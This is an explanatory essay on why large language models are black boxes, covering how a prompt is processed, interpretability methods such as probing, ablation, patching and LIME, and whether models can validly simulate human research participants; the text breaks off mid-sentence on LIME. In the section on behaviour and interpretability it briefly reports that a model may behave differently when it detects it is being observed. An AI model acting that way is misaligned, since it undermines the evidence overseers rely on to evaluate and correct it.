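# The black-box problem in large language models: can their internal decision pathways be interpreted and validated?

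## Why a language model is called a black box

A large language model is a program that continues text. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on models of this kind. Developers train a model on trillions of words by adjusting billions of internal numbers, called weights or parameters, until it predicts the next piece of text well. It can then answer questions, write code or fill in a questionnaire, though nobody writes down the rules for how it does these things. A black box is a system whose outputs people can see without understanding how it reaches them, either because it is too complicated or its owner keeps it secret. For language models, the black-box problem is whether anyone can find out how a model arrived at a particular answer and check that the explanation is true. The problem matters to engineers and regulators, and lately also to psychologists and social scientists, some of whom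 now give models surveys and experiments they used to give only to people.

### One prompt from start to finish

*From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026), a guide to language models for researchers, uses the example prompt "The study found that". Solar Open 2, for example, has 250 billion parameters in 48 layers, according to the *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026).

The software first splits the text into tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks, and looks up each token's number in a fixed vocabulary. Solar's vocabulary has 196,608 entries. Most common words are a single token, so this prompt is probably four tokens long. Other words are split in ways that don't follow their linguistic structure. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) describes a common tokenizer that splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness", which are numbered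 359, 71 and 66291.

Next the model replaces each token's number with a vector, a list of numbers learned in training. In Solar the list is 4,096 long. Tokens that appear in similar contexts get similar vectors. The model also uses each token's position, because the next operation, attention, would not otherwise reflect word order.

Attention moves information between tokens. Each layer has a number of attention heads (64 in Solar, so 3,072 in all), and each head multiplies every token's vector by three weight matrices to produce a query, a key and a value. To update the last token, "that", a head compares its query with the key of each of the four tokens. It multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products, which gives one score per token. It then converts the scores into weights that sum to one:

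$$w_j = \frac{\exp(q_4 \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{m=1}^{4}\exp(q_4 \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d})}$$

Here $q_4$ is the query of "that", $k_j$ is the key of token $j$, and $d$ is the length of the query. The head's output is the weighted sum of the four values, $w_1v_1 + w_2v_2 + w_3v_3 + w_4v_4$. If the weight on "study" is 0.7, most of what this head adds to the vector for "that" comes from "study".

A feed-forward unit then works on each token's vector separately. It expands the vector, applies a nonlinear function and shrinks the result back to the original length. Attention and feed-forward units both add their results to the existing vector, and the next layer starts from the sum.

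After the last layer, the model uses the vector at "that" to compute a score for every entry in the vocabulary and turns these scores into probabilities. In Barolo's illustration, "participants" gets 8%, "women" 6%, "men" 5% and "students" 3%, with the rest spread over thousands of other tokens. The software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the whole computation until it draws a token that marks the end.

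A setting called temperature, written $\tau$, controls how random the draw is. Its effect is to raise each probability to the power $1/\tau$ and rescale the results. At a temperature of 1, "participants" is 1.33 times as likely as "women"; at 0.5 it is 1.78 times as likely, and at 2 only 1.15 times. So a user may have seen "women" on one occasion partly by chance. That part is easy to explain, but it is hard to explain how the model arrived at the 8 and the 6.

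### All the numbers and no reason

The weights stay fixed once training ends, but the model computes a new set of numbers, called activations, for each prompt. For these four tokens, Solar's 48 layers output 48 × 4 × 4,096 = 786,432 activations, not counting those inside the heads or the feed-forward units. Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can print every activation and check the arithmetic behind each probability.

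A reader of the printout would still not know why the model ranked "participants" highest. The sentence may resemble a research abstract, where participants are often mentioned. Or this exact string of words may often precede "participants" in the training text, and the model may have stored the phrase. Rewording the prompt would weaken the prediction if the model relied on a stored phrase, but not if it relied on the sentence's resemblance to an abstract. The correct explanation, which may be a third one with no ordinary name, is contained in the numbers, but in a form nobody can read.

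*The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2009) quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg on the same difficulty with a glass of water. A computer that tracked every molecule would produce "a mountain of computer tape", and it is unclear how anyone would recognise turbulence or temperature in it. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) argues that a language model could likewise be written out in full as a single enormous mathematical function, which would be useless for explaining what the model does in a specific context. Millière and Buckner think the same problem affects sceptics who call a model "just" next-token prediction or matrix multiplication, because that description does not establish what mechanisms the model has.

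Zednik (2019), in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, explains why a network's individual parameters do so little to help people understand it. Parameters interact nonlinearly, so nobody can tell in advance whether changing one will transform the system's behaviour or make no visible difference. What a network has learned also often does not correspond to single parameters.

### Complexity and secrecy

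Cynthia Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) defines a black box as a function that is either too complicated for any human to comprehend or proprietary, and some models are both. Rudin's example of a model that is proprietary but may well be simple is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Outsiders cannot inspect its formula and may not even be able to query it. When a complicated model is public, people at least know its form and can try to analyze it.

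Open-weight language models, such as Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek R1, are black boxes because of their complexity. Their developers publish the weights but usually keep the training data private, so some secrecy remains too. A few projects publish everything. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes the release of the model's weights, data mixtures and training code. Open data helps answer some questions, since a researcher could count how often a phrase such as "The study found that participants" occurs in the training text. But publishing Instella-MoE's 16 billion parameters does not make them easier to interpret.

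Closed models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, are black boxes in both senses to anyone outside the company. An outsider sends text and gets text back, sometimes with the probabilities of the tokens. As *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) points out, how much the company exposes is a design choice, not a technical limit, and the industry trend is toward exposing less. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) compares researchers who study closed models to psychologists before modern neuroscience, who could study only behaviour. These researchers cannot use any method that needs activations, while the company's own engineers can use such methods on the same model.

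### Opaque to whom, and for what

That difference between outsiders and engineers fits a definition Humphreys gave when writing about computer simulations. A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements, meaning the steps that matter for judging its result. It is essentially opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible to know them all. On this definition, a process can be opaque to one person and not to another, and this can change with time. Which steps count as relevant can also vary. One mathematician may treat a step in a proof as part of the justification, while another may find it too trivial to mention.

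Zednik goes further and ties relevance to purpose. An element is relevant if the person can cite it to explain the output, and people need explanations for different purposes. In Zednik's example of a system that scores loan applications, a bank teller needs to know what format to enter the date of birth in. A rejected applicant needs to know which facts about them counted, and a regulator wants to know whether the system has linked a foreign birthplace to risk. Only the engineer who repairs the system needs the variables between input and output, and even they will rarely find single parameter values useful.

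How much someone needs to know about how a language model works inside depends on what they use it for. Somebody who uses a model to draft letters, and reads them before sending, may need to know none of this. A psychologist who wants to know whether a model's answer to a personality questionnaire reflects something stable or only a memorized answer key needs to know particular steps in how the model produced it. Zednik also takes "impossible" to mean impossible in practice, given limited time, money and computing power, so better tools can make more of a model knowable. Whether they can reveal enough for the psychologist is an empirical question.

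### What an internal pathway describes

An internal pathway is the chain of computations inside a model that leads from a given input to a given output. The term could cover anything from a list of multiplications to an explanation in terms of reasons, and the neuroscientist David Marr's three levels of description help to clarify it. Marr (1982) explains them with a supermarket cash register. At the level of the task, the register adds prices, because the total should not depend on the order of the goods and an empty basket should cost nothing. At the level of the algorithm, it represents prices as decimal digits, starts from the rightmost column and carries. At the level of physical implementation, it consists of wires and transistors. The levels are only loosely connected. Several algorithms can perform the same task, and a child adding on paper may follow the same algorithm as the register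 without any of its hardware.

People know what a language model is trained to do and how its hardware works, but not which procedure its trained weights carry out on a given input. The training task is to predict the next token, and that alone can explain some odd behaviour. Ku and colleagues report that GPT-4, a 2023 model, counted the letters in a list correctly 97% of the time when the answer was 30 and 17% of the time when it was 29, presumably because people write the number 30 more often. Finding this did not require looking inside the model. Keller and Eisenmann note that engineers understand the hardware very well and have the sequence of matrix multiplications written down. Those multiplications are an algorithm in a sense, but the same ones run for every prompt, so they don't explain how the model handles a particular one.

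Zednik gives an example of such a description from an experiment by Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema (2018), who studied small networks that evaluate nested sums such as 5 − ((2 − 3) + 7), reading from left to right. A network could work out each bracket as it closes, or it could drop the brackets and keep a running total, flipping signs where necessary. Both procedures end at −1, so a correct final answer does not show which one the network uses. But just after the 3, a network that works bracket by bracket should hold −1, and one that keeps a running total should hold 6. The researchers trained a second network to read the intermediate value off the activations, and the readings fitted the running total better.

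A reading of this kind shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the network uses it. Millière and Buckner compare it to throwing block letters into a pond, where a good enough instrument might recover the word they spell from the ripples even though the pond does nothing with it.

To show use, researchers turn to intervention, which means changing an activation on purpose and running the model on, to see whether the output changes as predicted. It comes in two main forms:

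- **Ablation** switches a component off, by setting its activations to zero or to some neutral value such as their average. Zednik describes a study of a network that generated pictures of churches, in which ablating the units that responded to trees removed trees from the pictures without spoiling them.
- **Patching** replaces activations with ones from a run on a different prompt. A researcher could record the activations at "inquest" in "The inquest found that" and insert them at "study" in the original prompt. If "participants" becomes much less likely, something at that place in the network matters to the answer.

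Single activations seldom correspond to anything a person can name, so researchers often translate them first with an autoencoder, a network trained to convert its input into another form and then reconstruct it. They commonly use a sparse autoencoder, which keeps most entries of the new form at zero for any one input, in the hope that each nonzero entry will match something recognisable.

### Three claims about one experiment

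Suppose a researcher describes a workplace pension to 600 people. Half of them see a form with the "join" box already ticked, and 80% of them say they would join. The other half see an empty box, and 55% say they would join. The researcher then gives the same two forms to simulated participants (a language model prompted to answer as a person would) and gets 78% and 57%. These results might support at least three different claims.

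**The output claim** is that the model's answers match or predict the human ones, here on the effect of a tick. The evidence for this claim comes from comparing the two sets of answers, and the claim can be true even if the model is completely opaque. In *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, Doboszewski and Elder (2026) defend this kind of trust in astronomy, arguing that scientists can rely on opaque methods if other methods independently check the results.

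**The model-mechanism claim** is that the model reaches its answers by a specified internal pathway. The researcher might propose that the model encodes the tick as a recommendation from the employer, and that this encoding raises the probability of "join". But social scientists have written a lot about the effect of default options, and the model could be reproducing the published pattern. Either pathway could produce the 78% and 57%. To tell them apart, the researcher would have to find where the model encodes a recommendation, ablate it and see whether the 78% falls towards 57%, which an outsider cannot do with a closed model.

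**The human-mechanism claim** is that people reach their answers in the same way as the model, so they too join more often because they take the tick as advice. This could be false even if the other two claims were true, since people might leave the tick alone because removing it takes effort. Millière and Buckner warn of a similar gap in benchmark tests, where a person may succeed by using an ability and a model by memorising patterns associated with it. The claim could still be true, since Marr's child and cash register may also share a procedure, but some of the evidence for it has to come from people. The researcher could tell a new group that a printing fault had ticked the box. If 80% of them still joined, that would cast doubt on the advice explanation for people, whatever the ablation had found in the model.

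## The opacity objection to language models as research subjects

Some researchers run experiments on language models to learn about people, using the model in place of human participants. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual method. The researcher gives the model background characteristics, such as age, gender and education, describes the experiment, and asks how a person like that would respond. A more elaborate version builds a "digital twin" of one individual from their past survey answers and interview transcripts.

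Other researchers want to learn about the model itself. They may give it a psychological test to find out whether it can track what someone else believes, using human scores only for comparison. Lin (2025), in *Large Language Models as Psychological Simulators*, describes a use that combines both purposes, in which researchers study how a model processes information in the hope of learning how people do it. They need a claim about how the model works, and then a further claim, built on the first, about how people do.

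The opacity objection applies to all of these uses. In Binz, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), *How should the advancement of large language models affect the practice of science?*, four groups of scientists debate one another. One group, Emily Bender, Carl Bergstrom and Jevin West, advises researchers who want to understand why outputs vary to "steer away from technologies as opaque as LLMs". Written out in steps, the argument runs roughly like this:

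1. Researchers run experiments to find out why subjects respond as they do.
2. Nobody knows the process by which a language model reaches its responses.
3. Different processes can produce the same responses, and one such process is repeating what the training text said about the human results.
4. So when a model's responses match people's, the match explains neither the model's responses nor the people's.

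### How much of the argument holds for each use

Plenty of research does not ask why something happens (step 1). An employer choosing between the two pension forms described earlier only needs to know which one gets more people to join. Even laboratory experiments often stop there, since random assignment can show that a ticked box makes people more likely to join without showing the mental process behind it. Hullman and colleagues distinguish the hypothesis, for example that average answers differ between two versions of a text, from the theory about the hidden processes behind the difference. The opacity objection applies to simulated participants when a researcher uses them to test the theory. The same distinction applies to studies of the model itself. Ku and colleagues could report that GPT-4 counted 30 letters more accurately than 29 without knowing its internal pathway, but the claim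 that a model reasons about other people's beliefs is a claim about process.

Not knowing the process (step 2) affects both uses, though how much anyone can find out depends on their access. Lin (2025) explains why language models are more opaque than older computer models of the mind. The designers of programs such as ACT-R and SOAR wrote a theory of mental architecture into the program, so critics could read the theory and disagree with it. A language model learns its patterns from an enormous and largely uncontrolled collection of text, and it contains no written theory that critics could examine.

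The claim that different processes can produce the same responses (step 3) is the hardest to reject. Lin (2024), in *Large language models as linguistic simulators and cognitive models in human research*, compares digital and mechanical clocks, which tell the same time by different means. Memorization makes the problem worse when models simulate human participants, because the human results that are easiest to compare them with are published and may well be in their training data. Hullman and colleagues cite a review of 53 studies comparing models with human subjects, only one of which tested the models on new scenarios. Researchers who study the model itself can address this more easily, since they can write new test items and need no human data for them. Lin describes models that did as well as people on a false-belief test, which asks what a character with a mistaken belief will do, but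 struggled after small changes to the scenarios.

The conclusion (step 4) is too strong. Lin grants that a close match is some evidence that a model has captured something about how people behave. A match on an unpublished experiment would also rule out simple recall of its result. But no match can distinguish between processes that all predict it.

Tracing a model's whole internal pathway for an answer would remove the opacity objection to studying the model itself, but not to using it as a simulated participant, because people might still reach the same answer by a different route. Part of the difficulty with simulated participants is therefore how models relate to people, which better tools for looking inside models cannot settle alone.

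### Mistaking a match for an explanation

Lin's 2024 paper lists six fallacies in the proposal to replace human participants with models. Two of them are equating next-token prediction with human intelligence and describing the model as though it had feelings and opinions. A third is assuming that a model answers like the average person. Developers train models to do better than people, and in tests GPT-4 beat people at detecting irony but did worse at recognising a faux pas. A fourth is treating a label such as "Black woman" in a prompt as standing for one fixed set of behaviours. A fifth is relying on models as the main tool for studying the human mind. Researchers who want to generalise from a model to people have to collect human data to check it, which defeats the purpose of replacing participants.

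Lin uses the term "alignment as explanation" for the inference that models and people share a mechanism because their answers match. Lin argues that matching answers are necessary but not sufficient for a model and people to be equivalent. As evidence that they aren't equivalent, Lin points to changes that affect them differently. Adding "let's think step by step" to the instructions improved models' reasoning scores but not people's, and typing errors in a survey question can shift the answers of some models.

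These examples come from models that are a few years old. Newer ones may be less sensitive to such things, but that would make them look more human without anyone having learned how they work. The point about explanation does not depend on Lin's much more contested claim that language models have no minds, because people can also be wrong about how a mindless object such as a clock works.

Wang (2026), in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, applies similar reasoning to models that predict what people will choose and then give reasons for the choice. Wang distinguishes predicting a decision, which is a claim about the model's output, from writing a plausible rationale for it and from explaining it. Explaining is harder because the account has to track what actually produced or shaped the person's choice. A system that predicted choices from statistical patterns and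 attached textbook psychology to them could predict and rationalise very well without explaining anything.

A model might correctly predict that most people will refuse a bet that pays $110 on heads and costs $100 on tails, and write that they refuse because losses hurt more than equal gains please. But people who merely dislike risk, or who follow a rule like "never gamble", would refuse too. Wang suggests tests that move the reference point from which people judge gains and losses. A researcher could first hand each person $100, then offer a choice between keeping it and tossing a coin for $210 or nothing. The stakes are the same, but the worst outcome now looks less like a loss. If people refused the original bet because of loss aversion, more should accept this one, while people who merely dislike risk should refuse about as often as before.

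Wang sets four requirements for researchers who claim to have explained a person's decision with a model. They should name what the explanation is about, such as sensitivity to losses or attention to one piece of information, and show that the evidence distinguishes it from a rationalisation. They should also use a test that suits that target and limit their claim to the task and population tested. Wang deliberately sets no numerical threshold, so readers could disagree about whether a study has done enough. But the requirements are specific enough for readers to identify what is missing from a study that reports accurate predictions and plausible reasons. Wang points out that even a rationale that faithfully described the model's computation would fall short, because it would describe the model and not the person.

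### Can good predictions justify trust in an opaque model?

The disagreement over simulated participants is partly philosophical. *LLM-based Simulations of Human Behavior in Psychological Research* (Flórez Sánchez, 2025) sorts the positions by their answers to two questions. The first is what makes something a scientific model of something else. Naturalists think this depends on the properties of the two things, as when a scale model resembles a bridge. Their opponents think it also depends on how scientists build and use the model. The second question is what could justify relying on a process that nobody can follow. Reliabilists accept an opaque process if its results have been right often enough. Non-reliabilists also want to know how it works, since a flawed procedure can produce correct results.

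Researchers who trust simulations tend to be reliabilists and focus on better prompts, further training on human data and comparisons with human answers. Those who distrust them tend to look inside the model or compare its activations with recordings of brain activity. Flórez Sánchez thinks that each side develops methods the other needs.

In *Grounds for trust*, a paper about computer simulations, Durán and Formanek (2018) defend reliabilism. They start from the puzzle of how mathematicians can be confident about statements that cover every whole number when nobody can check them all. Mathematicians can be confident because they trust methods such as proof by induction. Simulations raise a similar puzzle because most are epistemically opaque. Durán and Formanek restate Humphreys's definition of this term so that a process is opaque to people who cannot access and check all the steps that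 justify its result. Most simulations have far too many steps for anyone to check, so people could believe hardly any simulation results if they had to check every step first.

They look for justification outside the computation, in procedures that show the process is reliable. They name four sources: verification and validation, robustness analysis, a history of successful and unsuccessful use, and expert knowledge. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) describes how Durán later extended the approach to deep neural networks, which include language models. On this view, people have more reason to believe the output of a demonstrably reliable algorithm than that of an unreliable one, even if they can follow neither.

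Language models do better on some of the four sources than on others. Researchers can validate a model's results by comparing them with answers collected from people. Verification means checking that a program correctly carries out the intended calculation, which makes sense for a weather simulation with known equations. Engineers can verify that software multiplies a language model's matrices correctly, but nobody wrote down the procedure those matrices should carry out when a model answers as a 45-year-old teacher would. Robustness is doubtful where typing errors change the answers. Experts can spot an odd result, but their knowledge may not help much with a fluent and plausible wrong one. A history of successful use applies to a particular version of a model, which the provider may since have replaced.

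Reliabilism can therefore support an output claim only for the kind of question on which someone has checked the model. Flórez Sánchez warns against assuming, without further checks, that predictive success in one mental domain carries over to another. Predictive success also does not show that a model has captured the causes of the behaviour if several processes could have produced the same predictions, although some defenders of simulation make this stronger inference. Durán and Formanek's account does not support the inference, because they justify belief in results and not in any explanation of how the results come about.

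Non-reliabilists can also ask for too much. Flórez Sánchez calls it "overly rigid" to reject every scientific use of simulations for lack of guarantees, given how little anyone understands about the mind that the model would have to resemble. A researcher can reasonably use an opaque model to choose which of twenty experiments to run on people first. If the experiment the model ranks highest finds no effect, the human data will show it.

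### People are opaque too

Psychologists have always experimented on subjects whose inner workings they could not see. They often ask participants to explain their answers, but Nisbett and Wilson argued in 1977 that people's accounts of their own behaviour often differ from its real causes. Wang cites a later experiment in which researchers secretly switched the outcome of a choice, and participants still gave convincing reasons for the switched outcome.

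Hullman and colleagues point out that nobody can "open up the hood" on a human participant to check a stated reason. With a language model, a researcher can examine the activations instead of relying on the stated reason. They suggest training a model further to imitate human behaviour, then using sparse autoencoders to find which features of a text it responds to. This would give the researcher hypotheses about what human participants might react to, which could be tested in new studies on people.

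This reply defeats the version of the objection that says an unknown internal process is enough to disqualify a research subject, since psychology would then have no subjects. The reply is even stronger for studies of the model itself, because a researcher who has the weights can run the same input repeatedly and change one activation while holding everything else fixed, which no psychologist can do with a person.

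The fact that people are opaque too does much less to justify using language models as simulated participants. When a psychologist tests 600 people on a pension form, their opacity does not threaten conclusions about other people, because they belong to the population being studied. A model does not, so researchers have to show that its internal processes are relevant to people, and interpreting those processes only reveals how the model works. Psychologists have also spent decades learning how human answers go wrong and how to detect the errors, but Hullman and colleagues think that researchers will need different intuitions and measurements for models' errors. Wang draws a similar lesson from Nisbett and Wilson, that since psychologists treat people's reports as data that need checking, they have no reason to be more lenient with a model's.

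### Should behaviour come first?

Being able to inspect a model's internals is an advantage only if researchers have methods that can interpret them. Friedman and Duede (2026) argue in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that current methods are too fragile for this, at least for determining whether a model has beliefs, desires or intentions.

Friedman and Duede's main example is the search for beliefs. Researchers train a small classifier, called a probe, to tell from a model's activations whether the sentence it is processing is true. If the probe succeeds, they infer that the model represents truth, which would be one ingredient of a belief. An early probe trained on affirmative sentences failed on negated ones. Later probes did better, but Friedman and Duede worry that a successful probe may be detecting something that usually accompanies truth, such as being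 widely believed by experts.

Even a probe that detected truth might not detect belief. A defence lawyer may accept for a trial that a client is innocent without believing it, and either state could guide what the lawyer does in court. Philosophers tell the two apart by changing the circumstances, because belief responds to evidence, while acceptance depends on what is at stake. Friedman and Duede doubt that a probe could detect the difference. They propose observing how a model behaves as researchers vary its training, standing instructions, prompts, tools and access to the earlier conversation.

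They borrow the idea from a 2017 critique of neuroscience by Krakauer and colleagues, who doubted that anyone would discover flight by studying an ostrich feather. The critique also describes weakly electric fish, which sense objects in the dark through distortions in an electric field. Scientists had mapped how the fish respond to signals that cover the whole body, but did not realise that prey produce narrow, local signals until they watched the fish hunt. They then applied such signals and found a filtering mechanism that they would otherwise have missed.

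This seems right as advice about where to start, because someone who doesn't know what a model does in different situations has little idea what to look for inside it. But studying more behaviour only narrows down the processes that could have produced it, and several may remain. The small networks that evaluated nested sums could have reached every correct total by either of two procedures, and researchers had to look at the activations to tell which one the networks used. Friedman and Duede also mention that a model may behave differently when it detects that someone is observing it, which would undermine behavioural evidence in particular. They concede that work on internals may bring important results, and deny only that it will provide most of what there is to learn about models.

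### What secrecy adds

These problems apply even to models whose weights anyone can download. Closed models add others, which result from companies' decisions rather than from the models' complexity.

Crockett (2026), in *Making Automation Work for Social Scientists*, notes that OpenAI has not disclosed the training data for its GPT models, so outsiders cannot properly assess the models' biases. They also cannot check whether a model has already seen an experiment and its results. Hullman and colleagues regard this as a serious obstacle, because a model that has seen some of the test scenarios will look better at predicting people's behaviour than it is. They suggest using models with open training data, or studying only material that appeared after a model's training ended. A researcher can also define a limited set of scenarios, such as every variant of a bargaining game, and test the model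 on a random sample of them. The sample gives a fair estimate of the model's accuracy on the whole set, even if the model has memorised some of it.

Providers may also add instructions that the user never sees. *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* (2026) warns that these could stop simulated people from showing the behaviour a researcher wants to study, and that a provider can change the instructions between runs without notice.

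Changes to the model itself have already disrupted studies. One group that contributed to an article by Binz and colleagues could not reproduce its own results while revising a paper, probably because the provider had altered the model. *Probing Materials Knowledge in LLMs* (2026) reports repeating a prediction task about an electrical property of materials on GPT models over 18 months. Performance varied by up to 9% for GPT-4 and 19% for GPT-3.5. Random sampling may account for some of that variation, and outsiders have no good way to separate its effects from those of changes to the model.

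Eventually the provider withdraws the model. Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues (2026), in *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications*, searched the abstracts of biomedical papers and found 8,931 mentions of specific models, 78% of which referred to commercial models with closed weights. In 42% of all mentions, the provider had retired the model by the time of publication or planned to do so within two years. Of 172 papers that used Claude Sonnet 3.5, 57 came out after Anthropic had withdrawn it.

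*How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) recorded some families of models as unreachable. Its authors later suspected that a 60-second time limit in their own software had caused the failure, but they could not reproduce it to find out because the provider had withdrawn four of the eight model variants a month after the measurements.

Secrecy is only one reason that studies using commercial language models are hard to repeat. *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance* (2025) started from 69 software-engineering articles that used OpenAI's services and reproduced only two, both partially. It attributes most of the difficulty to problems that also affect other software-engineering studies.

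Human judgement is not perfectly repeatable either. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera (2026), in *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research*, note that two trained people often label the same text differently. They propose that a replication should count as successful if repeated runs recover the same distribution of results, even if individual answers differ. This is a sensible standard for models that choose words by random sampling, but researchers still need the original model to apply it. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera therefore recommend models with open weights, which researchers can save and reuse. In one comparison they discuss, a Llama model running on the researchers' own computers labelled text more consistently over several months than human workers did.

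McLoughlin, Palmer and colleagues (2026), in *Proprietary LLMs impede scientific transparency and reproducibility*, likewise call for open models and standard reporting in psychology. Crockett adds that companies control these models for purposes that differ from those of science. Open weights would keep model versions from disappearing, and open training data would let researchers search for experiments a model may have memorized. As with Instella-MoE, neither would make the model's internal pathway easier to interpret.

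### What each claim needs

For the pension experiment, a researcher would need the following to support each claim. Uniqueness here means that the evidence rules out other pathways to the same answers.

| Requirement | Output claim | Model-mechanism claim | Human-mechanism claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Prompts and answers, plus enough about the training data to rule out remembered results | Weights and activations | Weights and activations, and people to test |
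| Fixed version | Yes; a new version needs a new comparison | Yes; the next version may use another pathway | Yes, for the model's side of the comparison |
| Stated pathway | No | Yes, in enough detail that a test could refute it | Yes, in terms that apply to people as well |
| Causal test | Random assignment to the two forms, but no test of internals | Intervention on the model's activations | Intervention on the model, and an experiment on people aimed at the same step |
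| Uniqueness | No | Yes, for the model | Yes, for the model and for people |
| Correspondence with people | In the answers | None | In the answers and in the steps that lead to them |

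## What the literature on explaining black boxes asks of an explanation

Computer scientists were debating how to explain opaque programs well before researchers began giving questionnaires to chatbots. Most of the terms of that debate still come from three works. Doshi-Velez and Kim's *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017) is a position paper that proposes definitions and standards and reports no experiments. *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (2018), by Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues, classifies the methods that existed at the time. Rudin's 2019 paper in *Nature Machine Intelligence* is a polemic against explaining black boxes at all when the stakes are high.

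None of these papers was written with today's language models in mind. They mostly discuss classifiers, programs that sort inputs into a few categories such as "will be arrested" and "will not be arrested". A language model works much like a classifier when a researcher makes it choose between "join" and "don't join" on a pension form, so their standards for explanations transfer fairly easily to that use. The standards fit less well when the answer is a page of free text.

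### When a system needs explaining

Doshi-Velez and Kim define interpretability as the ability to explain a system's workings to people in terms they understand. Many systems, such as machines that sort letters by postal code, don't need it, either because their mistakes do little harm or because people have studied the problem and tested the systems long enough to trust them.

On this account, people need explanations when a problem is incompletely specified, meaning that nobody can write down everything they want from the system in a form that a computer could score. This differs from ordinary uncertainty, which can be quantified. Engineers may be unsure where a missile is, for example, but they can still calculate with that uncertainty. A bank that wants a fair loan system cannot list in advance every way the system might be unfair, so it cannot test for all of them. If people can see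 the system's reasons, someone may notice a kind of unfairness that nobody had thought to list.

Scientific understanding is their first example of an incomplete problem. A scientist wants knowledge, but nobody can completely state what knowledge is, so the best anyone can do is ask for explanations that people can convert into it. This helps explain why output claims and mechanism claims need such different evidence. Finding out which pension form gets more people to join is a complete problem because counting settles it, but finding out why that form works better is an incomplete problem.

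The definition emphasizes the reader's understanding and does not explicitly require an explanation to match what the system computes, an omission that matters for testing.

### Three ways to test an explanation

Doshi-Velez and Kim complain that researchers often judge interpretability by a standard of "you'll know it when you see it", and propose three grades of evaluation instead. The most demanding, application-grounded evaluation, tests explanations with real experts doing a real task. For a diagnostic program, researchers would give its explanations to doctors and measure whether the doctors diagnose patients better, ideally comparing the improvement with that from explanations written by other people.

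Human-grounded evaluation uses simpler tasks that lay people can do. Volunteers might see two explanations and choose the better one. In forward simulation, they get an explanation and an input and predict the model's output. In counterfactual simulation, they also see the output and say what change to the input would change that output.

Functionally grounded evaluation uses no human subjects. Researchers pick a measurable stand-in for the quality of an explanation, such as the depth of a decision tree (a flow chart of yes-or-no questions), and show that their method does well on it.

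Suppose a researcher explains the pension result by saying that the model treats a ticked box as advice from the employer. To test this by forward simulation, the researcher could give volunteers the explanation, show them a form on which a printing fault had ticked the box, and ask how often the model will answer "join". Volunteers who understood the explanation should predict something near the 57% for an empty box. If the model still answered "join" 78% of the time, that would be evidence against the explanation. The test would need a comparison group without the explanation, since people may predict a chatbot's answers quite well without it.

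The easier grades of evaluation depend on the harder ones. A short explanation scores well on a word count, but that is evidence of quality only if somebody has shown that shorter explanations help people. Results with volunteers matter only if the simplified task resembles the real one. Doshi-Velez and Kim therefore want researchers to link the grades. They imagine a table with real tasks as rows, explanation methods as columns and measured performance in the cells, which researchers could analyze statistically to find tasks with similar needs. They concede that filling it would take a lot of work, because every cell requires an evaluation in a real application. More modestly, they ask researchers to make claims that match their evaluations.

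All three grades can miss a false account of the mechanism. A volunteer who believed that the networks in the nested-sums experiment worked bracket by bracket would still predict every correct answer, although the activations suggested that the networks kept a running total. So passing a forward-simulation test supports a claim about the model's mechanism only if the test includes inputs for which the rival mechanisms predict different outputs.

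### Four problems under one name

Guidotti and colleagues found that researchers who talked about opening the black box were often working on different problems. They distinguished four problems, and the pension experiment can illustrate each.

Explaining the whole model means finding a readable model that gives the same outputs as the black box. The researcher could invent 1,000 employees with different ages, salaries and jobs, collect the language model's answer for each, and fit a decision tree to the answers. The tree would explain how the language model fills in this form, but nobody has a readable tree for everything a language model does.

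Explaining one outcome means accounting for a single answer, such as why the model said "don't join" when answering as a 45-year-old teacher on a particular salary. The explanation doesn't have to hold for anyone else.

Inspecting the model means showing how its output depends on some factor, often as a graph. The researcher could vary the age in the prompt from 20 to 70, keep everything else the same and plot the probability of "join". The curve might rise sharply at 50 without showing why.

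The last problem is to design a transparent model from the start. For the pension study, this could be a small statistical model trained directly on real employees' answers, or a language model whose computation people can follow, which researchers have begun to build.

The survey also distinguishes accuracy from fidelity. Accuracy is how often a model's outputs match the truth, and fidelity is how often a readable model's outputs match those of the black box. If the decision tree agreed with the language model on 950 of the 1,000 employees, its fidelity would be 95%. If it matched the real choices of only 600 of 1,000 comparable people, its accuracy would be 60%. When a model is often wrong, an explanation of it should reproduce its errors. The output claim about people therefore requires accuracy, while the model-mechanism claim requires fidelity. Fidelity alone isn't enough for the model-mechanism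 claim, because it compares only outputs.

Guidotti and colleagues set aside two complications for lack of literature: whether a researcher can query the black box at will, and whether the researcher knows all the features it uses. Anyone with access to a language model can run as many prompts as they can pay for, but the features it uses are hard to identify. The researcher knows the words in the prompt, apart from any hidden instructions the provider adds, but not what the model extracts from them. Guidotti and colleagues count trees, rules and linear models (weighted sums) as readable, and these work best on tables with named columns. They also note that software has to convert text into vectors first, and that people find the vectors harder to interpret than the text.

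### Explaining one answer by deleting words

The best-known method for explaining a single outcome is LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016). LIME is post-hoc, meaning that it is separate from the black box and explains its output after the fact. It only requires running the black box, so it works on closed models if they return a probability or the researcher can estimate one from repeated answers.

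To explain why a classifier called a review positive, LIME makes many copies of the review with random words deleted and runs the classifier on each. It then fits a linear model that predicts the classifier's output from which words are present, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original. The weights of this small model are the explanation. Formally, LIME chooses

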